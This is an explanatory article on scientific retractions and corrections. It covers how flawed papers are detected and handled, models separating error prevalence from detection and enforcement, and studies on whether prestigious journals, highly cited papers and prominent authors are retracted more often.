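# Where scrutiny falls in science, as shown by retractions and corrections

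## How a flawed paper comes to be retracted or corrected

A retraction is a published notice that readers should no longer rely on a scientific paper because of error, misconduct or another serious defect. A journal or its publisher issues the notice, and the paper usually stays online, marked as retracted. A correction, also called an erratum or corrigendum, fixes part of a paper and leaves the rest unchanged. These are the main formal ways scientists amend the published record.

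Several studies have found that retractions are concentrated in prestigious journals and among heavily cited papers and prominent authors, although thousands of recent retractions have come from much less prominent journals. Researchers disagree about what explains the concentration. Prominent papers may contain more faults, have more readers who notice them, or appear in journals that act more readily on complaints.

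### Who finds the defect

A journal may publish a paper with a fabricated image or a fatal mistake in the analysis that its reviewers missed. Nothing happens until somebody, sometimes the paper's own authors, notices the problem. *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature* (Grieneisen and Zhang, 2012) covers 4,449 papers retracted between 1928 and 2011 and lists who called for the retractions. The list includes editors, publishers, universities, lawyers, some or all of a paper's authors, and the US Office of Research Integrity, a federal agency that deals with misconduct.

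Rivals and colleagues who try to build on a result may also find that it fails. Detecting flaws this way is slow and uncertain. An interviewee in The Scientist's *Rising retraction rates* pointed out that an experiment that never took place is very hard to reproduce, and researchers who fail to reproduce a result may well blame their own technique first.

Outsiders find many of the flaws. On the website PubPeer, anyone can comment on a published paper, often under a pseudonym. For *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026), the psychologist Dorothy Bishop read the comments on 800 papers with at least 100 citations that publishers had retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025, to see whether any came before the notice. She had expected earlier comments on 10 to 20% of the papers and found them on 58%. Ten prolific commenters had made the first comment on 27% of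 the whole sample, though this figure is rough because many people post without a stable name. A comment that precedes a retraction need not have caused it, and the share could be quite different among papers that are rarely cited. Still, much of the checking of highly cited papers seems to depend on a few volunteers who choose what to read.

Software also helps find flawed papers. The Problematic Paper Screener, a public tool, searches the literature for warning signs, and one of its detectors flags papers that cite retracted work. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, tested that signal on 10.5 million biomedical papers. Over the next 33 months, journals retracted 0.27% of the papers with one such citation, compared with 0.035% of those with none. A flag is therefore a reason to check a paper, but the detector misses most papers that are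 later retracted, since 84% of the later retractions were of papers that cited no retracted work.

Whoever finds the defect must then report it to someone who can act on it. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, written by an editor-in-chief, describes whistleblowers as a frequent source of reports. Other people post on PubPeer and leave it to the journal to notice.

### What the journal does with a report

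An editor who takes a complaint seriously will normally ask the authors for an explanation and their data, and may ask their university to investigate. Most large publishers belong to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines set the usual standard. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarises the editor's options. A small error that leaves the conclusions intact, with no sign of misconduct, calls for a correction. Clear evidence of unreliable findings, or of misconduct such as fabrication, plagiarism or rigged peer review, calls for a retraction. If a problem is credible but unproven, the editor might publish an expression of concern to warn readers, for example while a university is still investigating or after it has declined to.

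An expression of concern may lead to a correction, a retraction, or a finding that the paper needs no change, or the question may remain open. COPE tells editors not to delay a retraction because authors or institutions are slow to respond. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has exposed many problematic papers, welcomed that advice but told Retraction Watch that journals can still take many months to publish a notice after deciding on it (*New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*).

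The editor may also do nothing. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023), in *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, classified 17,244 papers that had drawn comments on PubPeer and looked for any response from the journal. Of the papers they judged to deserve a notice, 21.5% had received one. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian research magazine, reported the figure's main weakness, which is that some complaints on PubPeer are unfounded and journals do not announce the investigations they drop. The 21.5% covers every kind of notice, so the share of complaints that led to a full retraction must be lower. In a smaller test, researchers from Australia and France reported the same kind of problem in 31 genetics papers to 13 journals. The journals treated identical concerns very differently, and some investigations had delays of almost three years, according to Times Higher Education's *Journals fail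 to take action over ‘fatally flawed’ experiments* (2021).

Even when a complaint succeeds, retraction can take years. In *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013) found that 2,047 papers were retracted a mean of about 33 months after publication. Retractions for misconduct took longer (47 months) than those for honest error (26 months). The interval also varies widely by publisher. In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026), Oppenlaender found medians from 41 days at IEEE, the engineering society, to more than four years at PLoS, a publisher of open-access journals. Any count of retractions for recent papers is therefore provisional, because many of those papers' eventual retractions have not happened yet.

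Corrections are harder to study than retractions because nobody collects them as thoroughly. Oppenlaender's extract from the main retraction database holds 46,087 retractions and only 790 corrections, because the database is meant for retractions. Errata outnumber retractions on PubPeer, where a 2021 study by Ortega of 39,449 papers found 2,308 errata, 1,531 retractions and 189 expressions of concern, according to Lovell and Robinson's summary. Most research on the uneven distribution of scrutiny uses only retractions, so it leaves out many cases in which somebody found a fault and the journal corrected it.

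### The number of retractions

The Retraction Watch database is the fullest public list of retractions. The blog Retraction Watch built it, and Crossref, a registry of article identifiers, now distributes it. Taylor reported in *Retraction Watch Launches Its Database of Papers* that the database held more than 18,000 papers when it opened in October 2018. Mohasel Arjomandi counted 62,735 retracted papers in the copy of 30 October 2026. Of these, 13,210 have a first notice dated 2023, more than in any earlier year, because publishers withdrew large batches at once.

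About half of the 2023 retractions involved paper mills, businesses that produce fabricated or very poor papers in bulk and sell authorship of them. Retractions linked to paper mills rose from 246 in 2020 to 6,782 in 2023. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* cites an analysis that traced 450 publications to a single mill, with more than 800 authors from 300 universities.

Retracted papers are a tiny share of the literature. Oppenlaender compared the 46,087 retractions at ten publishers with 42.6 million publications, a rate of roughly one in 900. In PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* found 14,717 retracted papers among 24.5 million from 1999 to 2022, or 6 in 10,000. The exact share depends on the years and publishers included, but it stays far below 1% in any broad count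 because journals publish millions of papers a year and retract thousands at most.

The share of papers that are bad can be much larger than the share that are retracted. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, cite an estimate that journals have published more than 400,000 suspected paper-mill products over 20 years. The October 2026 database labels 11,716 retracted papers as paper-mill work, about 3% of that number. The 400,000 are suspected rather than proven cases, but the estimate would have to be far too high for journals to have retracted most paper-mill products. The blog post *Retraction data are still useless* (2026) compares retraction rates with claims that 40 to 80% or more of the remaining literature is unreliable. That category is much broader than papers bad enough to retract, since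 an honest study that fails to replicate would not normally qualify for retraction.

Grieneisen and Zhang found that the yearly number of retractions rose 19-fold between 2001 and 2010, and 11-fold after they excluded repeat offenders and adjusted for the growth of publishing. The rise could mean that scientists were publishing more flawed papers or that journals were retracting a larger share of them. Steen and colleagues concluded that both were happening. In *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign* (2013), Daniele Fanelli, a researcher on scientific misconduct, gave more weight to scrutiny, arguing in part that corrections had stayed stable since the 1970s while retractions rose sharply. Ferric Fang, one of Steen's co-authors, told Retraction Watch that he had doubts about both Fanelli's method and his conclusions.

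The same disagreement arises over differences between journals, where two measures recur. One is the impact factor, which researchers commonly use as a measure of prestige. Under the definition in Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026), a journal's 2025 impact factor is the number of citations in 2025 to anything it published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years. A journal with 4,806 citations and 1,015 articles would have an impact factor of 4.7. Since its 2025 release, Clarivate has excluded citations to and from retracted papers but kept those papers in the denominator, so many retractions can now slightly lower a journal's impact factor.

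A journal's retraction index is its number of retractions per 1,000 papers published over the same period. Fang and Arturo Casadevall introduced the measure in 2011 and applied it to 17 journals. *Retracted science and retracted index* (2011), a notice from the European Association of Science Editors, reports that retraction frequency rose strongly with impact factor.

### Why the counts are ambiguous

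The stages described above each have a rate. Error prevalence is the share of papers with a defect serious enough to warrant retraction, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The detection rate is the share of those defective papers whose defect somebody finds and reports. The action rate is the share of reported defects that end in a published retraction. Multiplied together they give the share of papers that a journal retracts:

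**retraction rate = error prevalence × detection rate × action rate**

Suppose a journal has published N papers, of which D are seriously defective. People report F of the defective ones, and the journal retracts R of those. Then R/N = D/N × F/D × R/F, because D and F cancel, so the formula assumes nothing about how science works. It needs a small allowance for retractions of papers that had no such defect, as when a publisher accidentally prints the same article twice. Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, attribute variation between fields and countries to much the same three factors: "differences in research practices, scrutiny, and ease of retraction".

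Suppose Journal A retracts 0.1% of its papers and Journal B retracts 0.01%. The table gives three sets of rates that would produce this tenfold gap.

| What differs | Journal | Error prevalence | Detection rate | Action rate | Retraction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A | 2% | 10% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Detection | B | 2% | 1% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Errors | A | 4% | 5% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Errors | B | 0.4% | 5% | 50% | 0.01% |
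| Action | A | 2% | 10% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Action | B | 2% | 10% | 5% | 0.01% |

Each pair of rows corresponds to one of the disputed explanations. The attention explanation is that journals retract prominent work more often because more people examine it. The error explanation is that they do so because prominent work contains more serious defects. The enforcement explanation is that retractions mainly reflect where someone investigated and a publisher was willing to act. Real journals could differ in all three rates at once.

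Whether the journals differ in detection or in errors affects how far a reader can trust each one. Suppose each has published 100,000 papers, and Journal A has retracted 100 while Journal B has retracted 10. If only detection differs, A still has 1,900 defective papers in circulation and B has 1,990, so the two are about equally trustworthy. If only errors differ, A has 3,900 left and B has 390.

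Data on complaints would help with part of the problem. If people reported 200 defective papers in each journal, and Journal A retracted 100 while Journal B retracted 10, the gap would come from the action rate. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) compares the rates of PubPeer comments and retractions for journals and publishers in one branch of molecular biology. But the number of complaints itself depends on both prevalence and detection. In both of the first two cases in the table, people report 200 papers in Journal A and 20 in Journal B, so we could not distinguish the cases by counting reports or retractions. The same study also found suspected image duplication and irregular email addresses in many papers that had drawn neither a comment nor a retraction.

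One way to separate how common defects are from how often they are caught is uniform inspection, which checks every paper in a sample in the same way, however famous or obscure. If inspectors apply the same method and effort to equal samples from two groups of papers, they are about as likely to catch a given defect in either group, so a difference in what they find suggests that the papers themselves differ. Uniform inspection finds only the defects its method can detect, so a search for duplicated images will not reveal a badly designed trial.

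The other is a change in the attention given to existing papers. A paper's defects don't change after publication, so if retractions increase when a new group of readers examines a set of old papers, the increase must come from detection or from a publisher's greater readiness to act. Telling those two apart again requires knowing how many complaints the publisher received before and after.

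## Which papers, journals and authors are retracted most

The best-known evidence that prestigious journals retract more of their papers comes from a small study, *Retracted science and the retraction index* (Fang and Casadevall, 2011). It calculated the index for 2001–2010 at 17 journals with impact factors from 2 to 53.5, counting only articles with abstracts, which leaves out most letters, editorials and news items. The index was correlated with impact factor, with a p-value below 0.0001 on Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. With 17 journals, a p-value that small requires a coefficient of about 0.8 or more, so ranking the journals by retraction index gives nearly the same order as ranking them by impact factor. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, the New England Journal of Medicine had both the highest impact factor and the highest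 retraction rate of the 17.

This is a strong correlation in a narrow sample. Most of the 17 journals were either specialist titles in fields such as microbiology and immunology or famous general journals such as Nature, Science and The Lancet, and none had an impact factor below 2. Retractions are also so rare that one person's fraud can shift a journal's position. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön accounts for 10 of the 73 retractions at Science and 7 of the 47 at Nature that Grieneisen and Zhang counted between 1980 and 2011. Still, Murat Cokol and colleagues had already reported in 2007 that high-impact journals retract more papers, as Retraction Watch noted in *Is it time for a Retraction Index?* Fang replied in the comments that he and Casadevall had not known of that work, and that two methods reaching similar conclusions suggested a robust relationship.

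### The reason for the retraction

A year later, Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012) looked at the link separately for different kinds of retraction. For *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, they reviewed all 2,047 papers that PubMed listed as retracted in May 2012. Retraction notices are often vague about what went wrong, so they also consulted reports from the US Office of Research Integrity, news coverage and other records, which changed the apparent cause of 158 retractions. They attributed 43% of the retractions to fraud or suspected fraud, 21% to error, 14% to duplicate publication and 10% to plagiarism.

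They then plotted the number of retractions at each journal against its impact factor. The link was highly statistically significant for fraud and error, but weak. Impact factor accounted for about 9% of the variation between journals in retractions for fraud, 11% for error, and about 1% for plagiarism and duplicate publication combined.

The journals with the most retractions differed by cause. Science, PNAS and Nature together published 98 of the 437 papers retracted for error, and no other journal had more than seven. The Journal of Biological Chemistry (impact factor 5) had 37 retractions for fraud and Anesthesia & Analgesia (impact factor 3) had 33, just ahead of Science with 32. The two journals with the most retractions for plagiarism or duplication, Molecules and Cells and Phytotherapy Research, both had impact factors below 2.5.

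Unlike the 2011 study, this one counted retractions without adjusting for how many papers each journal published. A large journal will have more retractions than a small one even if its papers are no worse, and PNAS and the Journal of Biological Chemistry are very large. Each plot also covered only journals with at least one retraction of the relevant kind, which excluded the many journals that had never retracted anything.

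### Studies that find no link with journal rank

Several later studies seem to contradict these findings. The most informative, Nagella and Madhugiri's *Journal Retraction Rates and Citation Metrics* (2020), calculated retraction indexes for 2010–2020 at 32 anaesthesia journals, 23 neurosurgery journals and 41 clinical journals with very high impact factors. The retraction index did not rise significantly with impact factor in any of the three groups (Spearman coefficients of 0.14, 0.31 and 0.22). The number of retractions did rise with impact factor (0.50, 0.51 and 0.41). Comparing whole groups also gives little sign of a prestige effect. The high-impact clinical journals retracted 0.82 papers per 1,000 and the neurosurgery journals 0.79, although nearly all the neurosurgery journals had impact factors below 5.

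These results are weaker evidence against a link than they first appear. All three coefficients are positive, and with so few journals a moderate correlation could easily miss significance. Twelve of the 23 neurosurgery journals had exactly one retraction, so their indexes differed only because they had published different numbers of papers. When Nagella and Madhugiri took account of journal size and a second citation measure, impact factor did predict the retraction index in neurosurgery. The journals in the high-impact group all had impact factors above 13, so that group cannot show how they compare with ordinary journals.

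A few authors can sharply raise a journal's retraction rate, as happened in anaesthesia. The Canadian Journal of Anesthesia had 39 retractions in the period, or 17.4 per 1,000 papers, one of the highest rates in the study. Yoshitaka Fujii wrote 34 of the retracted papers and Joachim Boldt wrote the other five. Nagella and Madhugiri hold both anaesthetists responsible for systematic fraud. Without their papers, the journal's rate would have been zero, and the rate at the European Journal of Anaesthesiology would have dropped from 17.7 to 6.7.

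Anaesthesiology also stands out among leading journals. In *Retracted publications in medical journals*, Sebo examined the 15 journals with the highest impact factors in each of nine medical specialties, 131 journals in all after removing overlaps. He found 878 retractions, including 382 in anaesthesiology and only 18 in dermatology. Forty-seven of the journals had none. Sebo also gives rates of 7.0 per 1,000 for anaesthesiology and 0.6 for dermatology, but these are less reliable than the counts because his figures imply that the Canadian Journal of Anesthesia has published fewer than 500 papers in its history, whereas Nagella and Madhugiri counted 2,244 in about a decade. The counts still show that leading journals can have very different retraction records.

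*Patterns of retractions from 1981-2020* (Sharma, 2020) also found no significant relation between a journal's impact factor and its number of retractions, using 12,231 retraction records from the Web of Science. Sharma did not divide by the number of papers each journal published, so the result is weak evidence about retraction rates. The comparison also covered only journals with at least 20 retractions, so it cannot show which journals are more likely to reach that number. Sharma's table gives *Cancer Research* an impact factor of 91.3, while Fang and colleagues listed it at 8.16, which suggests a misplaced decimal point in Sharma's data.

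Other studies report only where most retracted papers appeared, which was usually in journals with low or middling impact factors. Samuel, Cherian and Thomas (2020), in *Comprehensive Analysis of Retracted Publications in Dentistry*, examined 198 retracted papers and found that 89% came from journals with impact factors below 4. *Investigate the relationship between the retraction reasons and the quality of methodology* covers 282 retracted systematic reviews, which pool the evidence from earlier studies. Journals with impact factors between 2 and 4 published 68% of them, and journals with impact factors above 6 published 6%.

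Paper mills provide the clearest case of retractions outside the top journals. In *Identifying common patterns in journals that retracted papers from paper mills*, Mascato Fontaíña, Candal-Pedreira and colleagues (2025) found 2,051 paper-mill articles that 142 journals retracted from 2020 to 2022. They sorted these journals by impact-factor quartile, where the first quartile is the quarter of journals in a subject with the highest impact factors.

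| Quartile by impact factor | Journals | Retracted paper-mill articles |
|---|---|---|
| First (highest) | 29 | 184 |
| Second | 50 | 624 |
| Third | 42 | 461 |
| Fourth (lowest) | 10 | 34 |
| Not ranked | 11 | 748 |

Among ranked journals, those in the second and third quartiles published 83% of the retracted articles. The unranked group is large mainly because the Journal of Physics: Conference Series had 494 retractions. Of the 142 journals, 35 had ten or more paper-mill retractions, and those 35 published 89% of the articles.

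The bottom quartile has very few retractions, so the pattern is not simply the reverse of the one Fang and Casadevall found. Mascato Fontaíña and colleagues had no comparison group of journals without paper-mill retractions, and they placed each journal in its most favourable subject category, which moves some journals up a quartile. They also caution that their data can include only journals that chose to retract. A low-ranked journal that publishes paper-mill work and does not retract it would not appear.

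### Counts, rates and dates

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing numbers of retractions with rates. Suppose that prestigious journals publish 5,000 of every 100,000 papers and retract 3 per 1,000, while all other journals retract 1 per 1,000. The prestigious journals will retract 15 papers and the others 95, or 86% of the total, even though a paper in a prestigious journal is three times as likely to be retracted. The figures for dentistry and systematic reviews are compatible with a higher, equal or lower retraction rate in prestigious journals, because neither study gives the number of papers that journals of each rank published.

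Counts can also mislead in the other direction. In anaesthesia, Nagella and Madhugiri found that journals with higher impact factors also published far more papers (a correlation of 0.77), which would give them more retractions even if every journal had the same retraction rate. This could explain some of the link that Fang and colleagues found in 2012.

Even two studies that both use retraction rates may use different denominators. The New England Journal of Medicine ranked first of 17 journals in Fang and Casadevall's data but 24th of 41 in Nagella and Madhugiri's high-impact group, with 0.59 retractions per 1,000 items. The studies cover different decades and compare different journals, but Nagella and Madhugiri also divided by everything PubMed indexes for a journal, including letters and editorials. The BMJ, which publishes many of these, had 29,792 items and 0.07 retractions per 1,000.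 This method favours general medical journals over journals that publish little except research.

| Study | Retractions covered | Measure | Relation to impact factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and Casadevall | 17 journals, 2001–2010 | Per 1,000 articles with abstracts | Strong and positive |
| Fang and colleagues | Biomedical papers retracted by May 2012 | Number per journal | Weak for fraud and error, almost none for plagiarism and duplication |
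| Nagella and Madhugiri | 96 clinical journals, 2010–2020 | Per 1,000 indexed items | Positive but not significant |
| Nagella and Madhugiri | The same journals | Number per journal | Moderate and positive |
| Sharma | Journals with at least 20 retractions, 1981–2020 | Number per journal | None found |
| Mascato Fontaíña and colleagues | Paper-mill articles, 2020–2022 | Number per quartile | Most in the second and third quartiles |

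The studies also disagree partly because they cover retractions from different periods and for different causes. Fang and Casadevall's data end in 2010, before journals began retracting paper-mill articles in bulk. Most of those articles had appeared in journals well below the top. The ranking of scientific fields by retraction rate seems to have changed too. Grieneisen and Zhang found that, up to 2011, engineering and technology had a smaller share of retractions than of the published literature. In a more recent analysis of retractions for misconduct only, electrical engineering, electronics and computer science had the highest rate, at 18 per 10,000 papers, twice that of the life sciences. Ioannidis and colleagues, who cite this analysis, note that large-scale organised fraud predominates in those fields, while traditional forms of misconduct are more common in medicine and biology.

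At least until about 2010, more prestigious journals probably retracted a larger share of their papers for fraud and error than other established biomedical journals did. The size of the difference is uncertain because the only strong correlation comes from 17 journals. The evidence does not support the same conclusion for plagiarism, duplicate publication or paper mills, which together account for a large part of all retractions.

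A journal's position can also change within months. Mohasel Arjomandi ranked biomedical papers by their journals' past retraction rates and checked which were later retracted. When the ranking was dated 30 September 2023, just before a wave of mass retractions, journals later retracted 6.8% of the top 1,000 papers, 94 times the average rate. When it was dated four months later, after the wave had passed, they retracted only one of the top 1,000 (0.1%). The top 10,000 papers in this second ranking were retracted less often than average, at 0.02% compared with 0.041% of all papers.

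This ranking gives every paper in a journal the same score, so the top 1,000 papers can come from a handful of journals. The ranking works well if those journals are partway through a clean-up and poorly if they have just finished one. A high retraction rate may therefore reflect what a publisher is doing that year more than any lasting feature of the journal. A study that stops at the end of 2022 could identify quite different journals from one that stops a year later.

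### Corrections by journal rank

Grieneisen and Zhang found 508 retractions in the first nine months of 2011, and reported that by June 2012 the Web of Science listed 12,189 corrections for the whole of 2011. Few researchers have compared corrections across journals of different rank, but the two studies below both found more corrections in higher-ranked journals.

*Errata in Medical Publications* (Hauptman, Armbrecht and colleagues, 2014) examined errata for articles published over 18 months in 20 general medical and cardiovascular journals. It found errata for 557 articles, or 4.2 per 100 published. Journals with higher impact factors had higher rates of errata, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.87, about as strong as the correlation Fang and Casadevall found for retractions. Most of the errors were minor, but about a quarter of the corrected articles, or roughly one in every 100 published,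 had at least one error that materially changed the interpretation of the data. The correlation covers errata of every severity, so it does not show that serious errors are also corrected more often in journals with higher impact factors.

The pattern is less regular in radiology and other imaging research. Hong, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *A comprehensive analysis of self-corrected publications in the imaging literature*, found 1,071 corrected papers from 1999 to 2018, or 0.30% of the field's output. Journals in the top quartile corrected 0.35% of their papers, those in the second 0.26%, the third 0.30% and the bottom 0.17%. The bottom quartile's rate was clearly the lowest, but the other three show no steady trend. Almost a third of the corrections concerned authors' names, affiliations or email addresses, which don't affect whether the findings are sound.

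Expressions of concern also appear often in famous journals. Grieneisen and Zhang found them for 58 articles, 24 of which were in five journals: the BMJ, The Lancet, the New England Journal of Medicine, PNAS and Science. They did not compare these counts with the number of papers the journals publish.

Like retractions in earlier years, corrections seem to be more common at higher-ranked journals, although the evidence comes from a small part of medicine. Retractions later shifted towards mid-ranked journals, but corrections are unlikely to have done the same, because an editor cannot correct a study that a paper mill invented.

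### Highly cited papers

Comparing papers within the same journal avoids many of these problems, since it holds the journal's prestige, size and policies roughly constant. Mohasel Arjomandi matched 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with unretracted papers from the same journal and year. In each of the five years before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as their matches. They received 0.66 times as many in the year after retraction and 0.47 times as many the year after that.

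Papers that journals later retract tend to be more prominent than their neighbours even before the retraction. The average difference is modest, though, and a minority of very highly cited papers could account for it. Many retracted papers attract little notice. Only 55% of Sharma's 12,231 records had any citations, although that set may include some retraction notices, which people rarely cite.

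Citations are also an imperfect measure of how many independent readers a paper has. Mohasel Arjomandi found that papers cited by an already retracted paper had 3.8 times the odds of later retraction as other papers from the same journal and year. Retracted paper-mill articles also clustered together in the citation network. Some of the extra citations to retracted papers may therefore come from other bad papers.

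None of the 20 most cited retracted papers in Fang and colleagues' data was retracted for plagiarism or duplicate publication. A copied paper usually adds nothing for other scientists to cite, while a fabricated discovery can attract a great deal of interest.

### Highly cited authors

Ioannidis and colleagues looked for retractions among the most cited scientists, taking roughly the top 2% in each of 174 subfields, as scored on a combination of citation measures. They removed retractions that were clearly the publisher's fault and checked the scientists' publications against the remaining 39,468. Of the 217,097 scientists on the list based on whole careers, 3.3% had at least one retracted paper. Among the 1,000 with the highest scores, 13.8% did. On a second list, based on citations received in 2023 alone, the corresponding figures were 4.0% and 11.1%.

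The study did not calculate the same percentage for other scientists, so the 3.3% cannot show that highly cited researchers have more retractions. The jump at the very top of the list is the evidence that retractions are linked to prominence. Elsewhere on the list, rank hardly matters. Scientists with a retraction had a median rank of 973 in their subfield, compared with 1,011 for those without.

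The main difficulty is that scientists with retractions publish much more. On the career-long list they had a median of 270 publications, compared with 160 for the others, and somebody with more papers has more chances to have one retracted. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. If every paper has the same independent chance *q* of retraction, the chance that a scientist with *n* papers has at least one is

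**1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

For a scientist with 160 papers, a 3.3% chance of at least one retraction implies a *q* of about 2 in 10,000. At the same *q*, a scientist with 270 papers would have a 5.5% chance, and reaching 13.8% would take about 700 papers. If the top 1,000 scientists typically have that many, output alone could account for the whole difference. If they have about 300, most of the difference would remain unexplained. These figures are only a guide to the size of the effect, because retractions are not independent. Scientists with retractions also tended to have more co-authors, so more people's mistakes or misconduct could affect their papers.

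Retraction rates also differ by field and country. On the career-long list, 5.0% of top-cited scientists in biomedical research had a retraction, compared with 1.8% in physics and astronomy and 0.4% in the social sciences. The share was 2.2% in the United Kingdom, 2.8% in the United States, 8.2% in China and 9.2% in India. These gaps are as large as many of the differences attributed to prestige, so a fair comparison of famous and less famous scientists would need to match them on field, country and number of papers.

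Most scientists on the list who had a retraction had only one, but in Grieneisen and Zhang's survey, 13 researchers accounted for 54% of all retractions for alleged research misconduct. Boldt had 88 retractions, the most of any author at the time. Totals can grow quickly because finding one fraudulent paper often leads investigators to check the author's other work. Fang and colleagues describe how the retraction of one 2010 article in the journal Blood led to 30 more from the laboratory of Naoki Mori, a Japanese cancer researcher. Twelve of Mori's retracted papers had been in print for at least five years. Studies that count each retracted paper separately count a case like this as 31 events, although it may have begun with a single discovery.

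## The case that prominent work is examined more

The simplest explanation for these patterns is that a paper with more readers is more likely to reach someone who notices its flaws. Suppose each reader of a flawed paper independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spotting and reporting the flaw. The chance that at least one reader reports it is about 10% with 100 readers and 86% with 2,000.

### A model of flawed papers and scrutiny

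Murat Cokol and colleagues took this argument further in 2007 with a mathematical model of publishing. In the model, reviewers may catch a flaw and reject the paper before publication. If they miss it, readers may expose the flaw later and bring about a retraction. The chance of detection at each stage can vary with a journal's impact factor. The researchers fitted the model to retractions at journals of different impact factors. They concluded that high-impact journals contain fewer undetected flawed papers, even though they retract more.

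Some algebra shows what this conclusion requires. Let *p* be the share of a journal's papers that are seriously flawed, and let *s* be the share of those that the journal ends up retracting (the detection rate times the action rate). The retraction rate is *r* = *p* × *s*, and the share of papers that are flawed but still standing is

**u = p(1 − s) = r(1 − s)/s**

When *s* is small, *u* is close to *r*/*s*. A journal that retracts ten times as often as another therefore has fewer unretracted flawed papers only if its scrutiny is more than about ten times as effective.

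Suppose 2% of an ordinary journal's papers are flawed and it retracts one in 200 of those, or 0.01% of all its papers. A famous journal retracts 0.1% of its papers. If it catches one in ten of its flawed papers, 1% of its papers are flawed and it is more reliable than the ordinary journal. If it catches one in 50, 5% are flawed and it is less reliable. Both possibilities fit the retraction counts, so a modeller has to choose between them by assumption or by inspecting the papers, for example for duplicated images.

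Defenders of the attention explanation can reply that a tenfold difference in scrutiny is quite plausible. An article in Nature may well have more than ten times as many readers as one in a minor specialist journal, including rivals with the skill to test it. But scrutiny need not grow as fast as readership. In the example at the start of this section, 20 times as many readers made detection only nine times as likely, because many of the extra readers would have found a flaw that someone else had already reported.

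### Retracted papers and matched controls

Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012), in *Governing knowledge in the scientific community*, compared all the peer-reviewed biomedical articles retracted between 1972 and 2006 with a matched control sample. Retractions were most frequent among highly cited articles, so they describe attention as "a key predictor of retraction". An author's prominence had no systematic effect.

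The result for authors need not conflict with the high share of top-cited scientists who have a retraction, because that share also depends on how many papers they publish. The result counts against one version of the attention explanation, that people examine a paper closely because its author is famous. Readers may instead choose which papers to examine by their topic and claims.

Furman and colleagues also found that retractions came less than two years after publication on average, which they took as a sign that the system works quickly. They acknowledged that they could not measure how much false science was in circulation. Their average covers only flaws that somebody eventually found, so it would be just as short if most flawed papers were never caught. *A systematic review of ENT retractions*, which covers ear, nose and throat research, found that journals with higher impact factors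 took longer to retract, which fits the attention explanation less well.

A more serious difficulty is that citations may be a sign of risky claims as well as of attention. Scientists are quick to cite surprising results, which are more likely than routine ones to be wrong because earlier evidence made them seem unlikely. Someone who fabricates data can also choose to fabricate an exciting finding. Retracted papers could therefore have more citations than their controls even if every paper received the same scrutiny. Matching papers by journal and year does not solve this, because one issue of a journal can contain both bold and routine claims.

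Defenders have a partial answer. Honest results that prove false are rarely retracted, so surprising claims would have to involve more misconduct or more serious blunders, not merely more false positives. Somebody also has to discover the defect, and other laboratories will test a bold claim sooner if they try to build on it. But attention is then only one of two causes, and the citation difference does not show how much each contributes.

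### Whether citations measure reading

Measuring scrutiny by citations also assumes that people who cite a paper have examined it. They may have read only the abstract, or copied the reference from another paper. The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers* describes a preprint on 172 clinical-trial papers by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers and attached expressions of concern or other notices to 79 more. Other scientists did not cite the papers less after the concerns became public. One researcher's papers may not be typical, and Furman and colleagues found that citations fall sharply after a retraction. Still, if scientists keep citing papers after a public warning, a citation is poor evidence that the person citing a paper has checked it.

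Authors can also inflate their own citation counts. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, Clarivate removes researchers from its annual list of the highly cited if they cite themselves excessively or arrange with others to cite one another. Ioannidis and colleagues found that retracted papers had more self-citations than other papers, according to a Nature report quoted in Slashdot's *Thousands of Highly Cited Scientists Have At Least One Retraction*. A self-citation raises a paper's count without adding an independent reader.

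Paper mills may do this on a large scale. According to the website Journal Metrics, Nature published an analysis in July 2026 of 33,159 papers from 20 high-impact molecular oncology journals. Software trained on known paper-mill articles flagged 12.3% of the papers as suspicious, and these had about twice as many citations as the others. A flag does not prove that a paper is fake. Journal Metrics suggests that mills cite their own papers, and that honest researchers like to cite the simple positive results mills tend to invent.

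Paper mills could create a misleading link between citations and retractions. Suppose that 12.3% of papers come from mills, that these papers have twice as many citations as genuine ones, and that they account for half of all retractions. Suppose also that citations have no effect on whether anyone notices a defect. If genuine papers average 1 unit of citations, retracted papers would average 1.5 and the whole literature 1.12. Retracted papers would therefore have about 1.3 times as many citations as the average paper.

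Mohasel Arjomandi found the same ratio between retracted papers and their matches. Paper mills are unlikely to explain all of that result, because his data cover papers retracted from 2000 to 2021 and journals retracted few paper-mill articles before 2021. They are even less likely to explain the findings of Furman and colleagues, whose data end in 2006. Paper mills are a greater problem for studies of recent retractions. Journals have retracted only a small fraction of suspected paper-mill articles, which also shows that a paper can collect many citations without anyone exposing it.

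Some evidence for the attention explanation does not rely on citations. In *Dynamics of Cross-Platform Attention to Retracted Papers*, Peng, Romero and Horvát (2021) compared the attention that 3,851 retracted papers received on social media, in the news and on other websites with the attention received by unretracted papers from the same journals with similar publication years, numbers of co-authors and author impact. The retracted papers received more attention after publication, including from news outlets and online reference sites, where a ring of authors who cite one another would have little influence.

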